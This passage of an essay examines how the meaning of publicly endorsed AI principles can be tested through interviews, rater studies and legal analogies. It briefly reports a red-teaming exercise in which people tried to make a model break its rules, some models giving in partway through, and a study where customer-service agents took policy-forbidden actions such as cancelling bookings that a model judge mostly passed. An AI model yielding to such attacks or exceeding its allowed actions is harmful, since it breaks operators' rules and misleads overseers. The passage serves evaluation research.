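The item is also hard to answer because it covers both wording and intent, and a sentence can be interpretable but still ambiguous. Under one of the ten principles, the AI should "represent the unique qualities of subjects" to give balanced perspectives. "Subjects" could mean topics or people. A reader who assumes it means topics, without considering the other meaning, will find the principle clear.

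A paraphrase probe would have tested this. The researchers could have asked each person to restate the principle and to sort two or three responses by it. They could also have gone back to the people whose reasons they used, although that would have been difficult because the reasons came from existing datasets. Bell and colleagues call the result a candidate constitution. They point out that stakeholders never saw the principles while the software was selecting them, and say developers should ask the people affected to discuss and ratify a constitution before using it.

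### Asking people to approve a summary

Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman came closer to a real interview in 2024 with a method called moral graph elicitation. A participant says how an AI should respond to a difficult request, and a chatbot asks about the reasons for the answer. The chatbot then writes a short summary of the value the participant expressed, which the participant reviews. They tried this with 500 Americans and three divisive requests, including one about abortion. Of the participants, 89% felt that the process represented them well.

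This method includes follow-up questions and a chance to reject the summary, both of which the OpenAI survey lacked, but it doesn't test whether the summary captures what the person meant. Someone can approve a summary because it sounds thoughtful and flattering, or because they don't want to argue with a chatbot. A better test would be to ask them to sort a few new responses and check whether someone else could predict the results from the summary. Participants also compared values to decide which was wiser, so they had to interpret summaries of what other people cared about, and they could have interpreted those summaries differently.

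*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) shows why approval is weak evidence. Twenty people texted a chatbot for a month, then spent two hours judging how well an AI had understood their values from the messages. They saw a map of topics that mattered to them, read responses the AI had written in their voice, and heard its explanations. By the end, 13 were convinced that AI can understand human values. But the AI's predictions of their answers to a standard values questionnaire were only moderately accurate. It tended to overestimate how much people valued self-direction and underestimate how much they valued tradition.

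Participants in the interviews were most willing to accept the AI's imitation of them when it matched both what they would say and how strongly they would say it. A developer summarizing someone's view of balance should therefore record whether the person wants a strict rule or a mild tendency. Otherwise the person may approve a sentence that identifies their view but misstates how strongly they hold it. Yun and colleagues let people respond at length to an interpretation of themselves, but the AI inferred their values from casual conversation, so the study can't show what people mean by a statement they have endorsed.

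### Researchers have interviewed raters

The clearest use of cognitive interviewing in an AI project involved people who label data. In *Annotator in the Loop*, Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues (2024) worked with seven American raters to label 11,973 online comments for qualities such as curiosity, respect and moral outrage. The comments were written by people, not a model, but the problem was similar, because a rater can confidently apply an ordinary word like "respect" in a way the researchers didn't intend.

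Schmer-Galunder and colleagues used cognitive interviews to choose their raters. In a 30-minute session, each candidate labelled some examples while thinking aloud. The raters then had three group training sessions, in which they labelled comments separately and discussed their disagreements. The researchers revised the definitions in response until training ended. One researcher then met each group weekly and used cognitive interviewing in those meetings too. For this technique, they cite the Census Bureau's study of what people count as working.

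The meetings showed that the definitions still allowed more than one reading. "Compassion", for instance, could mean taking another person's perspective or having empathy, and empathy could be about what the other person thinks or what they feel. Raters were still finding new difficulties weeks after the definitions were final. One rater advised the researchers to finalise definitions only after the training week.

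Agreement was much higher than in an earlier project, where crowd workers had labelled similar data from a template without discussion. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha rose from 0.19 to 0.63 for curiosity and from 0.31 to 0.44 for constructive comments. The average gain across the five qualities the researchers could compare was about 0.25.

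The gain in agreement can't all be attributed to the interviews, because the new raters also went through a selection process, had hours of training and weekly contact with a researcher, and labelled different comments. Two earlier pilot studies, each with 40 crowd workers, suggest that better definitions alone explain some of the gain. After the researchers refined the definitions between the pilots, agreement improved for almost every quality, and its range rose from 0.09–0.25 to 0.12–0.43.

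The raters reached higher agreement by discussing their readings until these converged. This is useful if a developer wants graders to apply a definition in the same way, but if endorsers did it, their original readings would be lost before anyone had recorded them. The raters were also a narrow group. Only one placed themselves left of centre, and none chose the centre or the right, so a different seven might have agreed just as well on a different idea of moral outrage.

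### What raters' written reasons can reveal

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) found conflicting readings without interviews. In January 2024, 225 people produced 8,360 conversations for this Google DeepMind red-teaming exercise, in which they tried to make a model break its rules. Two annotators rated each conversation on a four-point scale for whether the model had broken a particular rule, and wrote down their reasons. If their ratings were at least two points apart, a third person read both sets of reasons and gave their own rating.

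Agreement was moderate, with an alpha of 0.50. The researchers read the annotators' explanations and found that some disagreed because they had interpreted the instructions differently. Some thought that a fictional story containing harmful stereotypes broke the rule, while others didn't. Annotators also disagreed about conversations in which the model followed the rule at first and gave in later. Some argued that the attacker was to blame for tricking it.

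These reasons are more informative than the labels alone. With the annotator policy models, researchers could only infer from labels what annotators objected to. An annotator who writes "it's only a story" states the exception they are making. But Weidinger and colleagues don't report how much of the disagreement came from different readings of the instructions, so the study shows that the problem occurs but not how common it is.

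The third person could decide that one story broke the rule, but two other annotators might disagree in the same way about another story the next day. An interviewer would have asked whether fiction can ever break the rule, and whether it matters if the story endorses the stereotype. The rule's authors could then have settled the point for everybody. The procedure also overlooked annotators who gave the same rating for different reasons, because only a gap of two points triggered a review.

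### Few annotation teams seem to check content validity

Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications and interviewed 10 researchers who had worked on annotation teams to learn how such teams judge the quality of their labels. They concluded that teams rarely consider content validity and rely heavily on agreement between annotators, who can all misunderstand a concept in the same way.

Eight of the ten researchers interviewed described looking over some labels to see whether they seemed right, and seven described calculating agreement, but only three described trying to establish content validity, by basing their guidelines on established theories. The interviewees were a small group chosen for varied experience, so these counts don't give a rate for the whole field. One interviewee said agreement is so popular because peer reviewers accept it, even when researchers know they should be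 doing more.

Harvey and colleagues distinguish several causes of bad labels, two of which are easy to confuse. Ambiguity means the instructions don't settle which label is right. Subjectivity means the label depends on the annotator's own values or beliefs. The researchers suggest telling the two causes apart by having the same annotator label the same item again later.

A consistency check will catch annotators who are guessing, but it probably won't separate ambiguity from subjectivity, because an annotator who always applies the same unintended reading will pass. Someone has to ask annotators what they think the instructions require.

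Mistaking the cause of disagreement can also hurt annotators. Harvey and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Zhang and others in which managers often treated low agreement as a sign of careless work, rejected the labels and refused to pay. If the instructions were ambiguous, those annotators lost money because of the managers' wording, and the next group would have faced the same ambiguity.

One interviewee described a more promising check, in which their team asked people who knew the relevant theories how clear, concise and practical each proposed label was, and how well it fitted the theory. This suits a concept that scholars have defined. For a principle that the public endorsed, the developer would have to ask the endorsers how well a criterion fits. The developer should also have them judge some responses, because people can agree with a criterion and still reject many of the responses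 that meet it.

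## How should the findings change a drafted criterion?

After the interviews and the sorting, a developer will have many remarks and verdicts that contradict the draft criterion. A mismatch can have any of four causes, and rewording the criterion is the right remedy for only one of them.

| Finding | Typical signs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Participants misunderstood the task | They reject clear cases, or change their verdicts when the interviewer explains the exercise again | Fix the instructions and repeat the sorting |
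| The criterion misses a reading that most endorsers share | Most people give the same verdict for similar reasons, and the criterion gives the opposite one | Rewrite the criterion |
| Endorsers hold several stable readings | People disagree, but each person's explanation predicts their own verdicts | Split the principle, or return it to the public |
| Endorsers have no settled reading | The same person gives different verdicts on different days, or accepts a reversed version of their own paraphrase | Don't treat the endorsement as support for a specific rule |

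The developer should first rule out a misunderstood task, because it can look like any of the other three. A participant who judges the user's request instead of the model's response gives no evidence about balance, however firmly they answer.

Several stable readings are harder to distinguish from no settled reading, because both can produce the same totals. Suppose 11 of 24 people accept the requested debate brief (vignette D) today, and 11 accept it next week. If they are the same 11, the endorsers probably hold two stable readings. If about half of the second 11 are people who declined it the first time, many participants are deciding afresh each time. The developer has to compare each person's two answers to find out.

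If a statement has two stable readings, the developer could put two narrower statements to a vote, such as "Each answer should be balanced" and "The AI should help people on every side equally well". Each would need an example, or voters would interpret the new statements in different ways too.

Another vote on the same words won't help if people have no settled interpretation of them. Many people may agree that an AI should give the "most worthwhile" response simply because they see nothing to object to. The developer can still write a specific rule based on that phrase, but should present the rule as its own decision.

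### Rewriting the balance criterion

For a criterion that misses a shared reading, the revision could go like this:

1. Divide the draft into separate requirements, including any that it only implies.
2. List the remarks and verdicts that support or contradict each requirement, giving most weight to what people said unprompted.
3. List what participants asked for that the draft leaves out.
4. Change a requirement if the interviews and the sorting point the same way, and record the evidence beside the change.
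5. Apply the old and new versions to the same vignettes, and look for losses as well as gains.

The fourth step uses both remarks and verdicts as evidence, because an interviewer can lead someone into a remark and a verdict can have several explanations.

| Draft criterion | Interview with the bookkeeper | Sorting | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to every topic (implied) | He wants a plain answer about the flat earth | Most people rejected equal space for denial of a settled fact | Limit it to questions where informed people disagree |
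| At least two opposing positions | He wants to hear who is for and who is against | Most accepted the two-sided answer about the tax | Keep, as "the main positions" |
| Equal space | He doesn't want weak cases padded | Most accepted more space for the better-supported side | Delete |
| Nothing about wording | He objects to "reformers" and "extremists" | Most rejected "industry shills" | Require neutral wording |
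| Nothing about evidence | "Just tell me" | Most accepted a response that favoured the better-supported side | Require the response to say where the evidence points |

The revised criterion reads: "Where informed people disagree, the response states the main positions in neutral wording; where the evidence favours one, it says so."

On the five vignettes other than the debate brief, the old draft matches 60 of the 120 invented judgments (50%) and the revision matches 98 (82%). The revision loses no matches and gains 12 on tooth decay, 16 on the loaded wording and 10 on the response that gives more space to the stronger case, assuming the response also says that the evidence favours that case.

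The debate brief remains an open question, and keeping it open requires an extra instruction to graders. A grader who read the new criterion literally would fail the brief, because informed people disagree about the tax and the brief states only one position. The developer would then have unintentionally sided with 13 people against 11. Until the developer has asked more people, it should tell graders to skip this criterion when a user requests only one side.

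### Whose reading should govern?

The revised criterion still contradicts 22 of the 120 judgments, because some participants disagreed with the majority. Drafters can choose whether to follow the majority, and lawyers have long argued about similar choices.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares an AI model applying a principle to a judge applying a law. Both need some power to decide cases that nobody described in advance, and both might use it against the public's wishes. Caputo cites the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who argued that lawmakers can't settle everything beforehand because they don't know what facts will arise and haven't fully decided what they want. The second reason applies to the bookkeeper, who said he hadn't thought about the flat earth.

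Adopting the majority's reading counts every endorser equally, matches as many of their judgments as any single rule can, and lets the developer explain its decision in a sentence. But the majority can come almost entirely from one group. Suppose three-quarters of endorsers belong to the larger of two opinion groups, and 80% of that group and 20% of the smaller one want space to follow the evidence. Then 65% of all endorsers want it, but its score on the measure the 2023 consultation used to select statements would be 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, far below the cut-off of 0.723. It would be inconsistent to require both groups' agreement to adopt a statement and then let one group decide what it means.

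This is a good argument for requiring each group to accept the reading. The requirement protects the smaller group and keeps to the terms on which the public adopted the principle. However, a small group could then block every specific rule, and sometimes no reading would pass. The developer could limit the criterion to cases where the groups agree, but it might then provide little guidance on politics.

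There are also reasons to let the drafters decide what a principle means. They can see all 75 principles at once and make them fit together, and they know what a grader can check. Somebody also has to decide the cases that no endorser considered, and if the drafters do it, the public knows whom to hold responsible. But if the drafters' reading overrides one that the endorsers clearly share, the developer can no longer claim that the rule comes from the public.

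It seems reasonable for the drafters to adopt a reading that every group shares, and to consult the public again when groups firmly disagree about something important. They can decide the other cases themselves and present those decisions as their own.

People revising a drafted criterion would decide better with a record of what people meant by the statements they endorsed. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) points out that legislatures leave documents that help courts interpret a law, while Constitutional AI has no equivalent. Coded interviews could serve that purpose, although lawyers disagree about how much weight legislative records deserve.

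### When vagueness is worth keeping

Lawmakers sometimes leave a law vague on purpose. As He and colleagues explain, people who disagree about details can all vote for a text that each reads differently. Broad wording also lets a rule adapt to unforeseen circumstances. Both advantages apply to a criterion about balance. A statement about debate briefs might divide people who share the general principle, and nobody knows what users will ask for next year.

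The drawback of a broad rule is that someone has to interpret it each time it comes up. A legal system has appeals and precedents to keep interpretations consistent, and He and colleagues argue that AI training lacks comparable protections. A grader model might count only physical injury as "harm" in one conversation and include hurt feelings in the next, without anyone noticing.

Vagueness is easier to defend in a principle than in a criterion. The developer could keep the balance principle broad and attach a growing list of decided vignettes to it, much as courts accumulate precedents. The debate brief would be listed as undecided. This is more honest than a precise rule that implies the endorsers settled the question, and more useful to a grader than the word "balanced" alone.

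### Why 82% is not a fair test

The drafter wrote the new criterion after seeing the verdicts, so it was almost bound to match them. It agrees with the majority on all five vignettes and scores 98, the highest score possible for a pass-or-fail rule. But an arbitrary rule that failed any refusal and any response mentioning teeth or shills would also score 98.

New vignettes would expose the silly rule. They should cover other subjects, such as immigration, vaccines and a dispute with a landlord, and someone other than the drafter should write them. Many should be cases where the old and new criteria give different verdicts, because cases where the verdicts agree can't show which version is better.

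New participants matter because a majority among 24 people may be partly luck. Seventeen accepted extra space for the stronger case, but the 95% confidence interval for endorsers in general runs from about 49% to 87%, so the true figure might not be a majority. The original participants have also spent an hour discussing balance and may have picked up distinctions that other endorsers don't make.

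The new participants should sort responses under the public's statement, without seeing either criterion. Suppose 30 of them each sort ten new vignettes, and the old criterion matches 150 of the 300 judgments (50%) while the revision matches 219 (73%). The drop from 82% would not be a concern, because some of the original fit was luck. If the revision matched only 160 judgments (53%), the developer would have learned mainly how people judge responses about sugary drinks, and little about what they mean by balance.

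### Finding faults is easier than fixing them

Survey researchers have good reason to insist on this second test. In *Testing and Evaluating Survey Questions*, Presser and colleagues (2004) knew of only one study that clearly addressed whether pretesting improves measurement. In that study, Barbara Forsyth, Jennifer Rothgeb and Gordon Willis examined an 83-item questionnaire using expert review, a coding system for question faults, and cognitive interviews. They rewrote the 12 questions most consistently found faulty across the three methods, then compared the old and new versions in a field experiment.

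The questions that researchers expected, based on the pretests, to cause problems for respondents or interviewers did so in the field. But the revised questions generally did no better than the originals. Coders who analysed the interviews found as many problems with the revised questions, and the interviewers thought the revisions were easier for respondents but harder for themselves.

The study may make revision look worse than it is. The researchers chose the most flawed questions, which often had several faults at once, and they didn't pretest the revised versions before the experiment.

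A more recent experiment had a similar result. Lenzner, Hadler and Neuert (2022), in *An experimental test of the effectiveness of cognitive interviewing in pretesting questionnaires*, revised a question about financial knowledge after ten cognitive interviews, then gave 2,200 people in a web survey either the old or the new version. The interviews had identified real problems, but revising the question did not necessarily improve the data. Lenzner and colleagues recommend doing several rounds of interviews and testing the revised wording.

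A developer can compare each version of a criterion directly with endorsers' verdicts, whereas a survey researcher often has no way to know the right answer to a question. This makes a failed revision easier to detect, but it doesn't help the drafter write a better one.

### Rules that model judges agree on

Interviews are slow, so a developer might prefer to have a language model find and remove the ambiguities. He et al. tried this with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution and real chatbot conversations from the WildChat dataset.

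They needed interpreters who would read a rule differently, so they gave one judge model 12 strategies based on the canons that courts use to interpret laws. One strategy follows the ordinary meaning of the words, another the purpose of the rule, and another treats anything the rule doesn't cover as outside it. Under each strategy, the model said whether a response complied with the rule. The researchers measured disagreement as the entropy of the answers:

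D = −Σ P(*y*) log₂ P(*y*)

P(*y*) is the share of interpreters who gave answer *y*, either yes or no. D is 0 if all 12 agree, about 0.41 if one dissents, and 1 if they split six to six.

A second model then rewrote the five rules that caused the most disagreement. In one method, the researchers showed this model three disputed conversations and kept the best of ten rewrites in each round. In the other, they trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward for reducing disagreement and a smaller one for staying close to the original text:

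reward = 0.8 × (1 − D) + 0.2 × (1 − edit distance)

Here D is an average over the disputed conversations, and edit distance measures how much of the text changed.

The researchers tested the rewrites on 5,000 other conversations. Disagreement about whether a response must "minimize overall threats to humanity" fell from 0.413 to 0.033 when the rule became "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity". Disagreement fell from 0.265 to 0.027 when a rule that responses must "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty was changed to require that they "not promote or condone" it.

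The torture rule probably became clearer partly because it now requires less. An answer about spreadsheets plainly obeys the new rule because it doesn't promote torture, but it's debatable whether such an answer "opposes" torture, as the old rule required. Most of the seven annotators who checked the rewrites thought this one had not substantially changed the rule's meaning.

The method without training did worse, and its rewrites failed this check for four of the five rules. One rewrite turned a rule about minimising long-term risks to humanity into a demand for an original "safety-promoting song or rhyme". The model had apparently fitted the rule to its examples, as a drafter might do with five vignettes about sugary drinks.

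In a separate experiment, He and colleagues kept the rules unchanged and told five models which strategy to use. Without this guidance, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations for 20 of the 56 rules. Guidance usually reduced disagreement about the five most disputed rules. For a rule about preferring human control, disagreement fell from 0.64 to 0.43 under the best strategy but rose to 0.67 under the worst.

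These methods help find words that models interpret differently, but agreement among models doesn't show that they share the endorsers' reading. Graders who counted positions and compared paragraph lengths would almost never disagree about the old balance criterion, yet that criterion matched only half of the endorsers' judgments. He et al. acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee fidelity to the rulemaker's intent. Their annotators compared each new rule with the old one, so they couldn't have noticed if the old rule already differed from what the public meant.

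*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) shows that a model judge can be consistent but wrong. AI agents handled 2,160 customer-service conversations for airlines and shops, and a language model judged whether each had gone well. When it judged the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final database with the correct one, only 56.2% of the time.

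In 11 conversations, human annotators confirmed that the agent had made a change the company's policy forbade, such as cancelling a booking it should have left alone. The judge passed at least 10 of them, even when it had the policy. A stronger judge passed six without the policy. When Im gave it the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the conversations that had gone correctly. So a developer can't assume that a judge will apply a rule properly just because it has the text.

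### The grader should sort the vignettes too

The simplest check is to have the grader sort the vignettes the endorsers sorted, using the revised criterion and the instructions it will have in practice. It should be able to answer "doesn't apply" as well as "pass" and "fail". Otherwise it must pass or fail the tooth decay response, although informed people don't disagree about the answer.

This could reveal a problem with the revised criterion. If a grader treats the evidence on sugary drinks as favouring one side, it might fail response A, which gives both sides equal space, because A doesn't say which side is stronger. That is a fair reading of "where the evidence favours one, it says so", but 22 of the 24 endorsers accepted A, so the criterion would then match 78 of the 120 judgments (65%) instead of 98.

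The developer could add a definition to the grader's instructions: "The last clause is about factual claims. A response about whether to adopt a policy may say which side has better evidence, but doesn't have to." The grader should then pass both the response that treats the two sides equally and the one that favours the stronger case, as most endorsers did.

Conrad and Schober found in *Conversational Interviewing and Data Quality* that definitions like this help people with borderline cases, such as whether a floor lamp counts as furniture. In a national face-to-face survey, letting interviewers explain terms improved the answers without substantially increasing the differences between interviewers (West, Conrad and colleagues, 2018, *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?*).

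But without clear instructions, people don't always give consistent explanations. Conrad and Schober (2000) describe a small study at an organisation where interviewers were supposed to use standardised techniques. Some did so strictly, while others improvised explanations when asked, and on average they departed from the technique 20% of the time. The developer should therefore write down its definitions and give every grader the same ones, instead of letting supervisors answer questions as they arise.

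These studies were about people, so the developer has to test whether a definition works on a model. The developer can run the grader on the vignettes with and without the definition and compare both sets of verdicts with the endorsers'. Human graders can also paraphrase the criterion and explain their verdicts, and the developer can correct any misreading. If the developer replaces the grader model, it should repeat the test with the new one, since He and colleagues found that models differ in how broadly they read the same rule.
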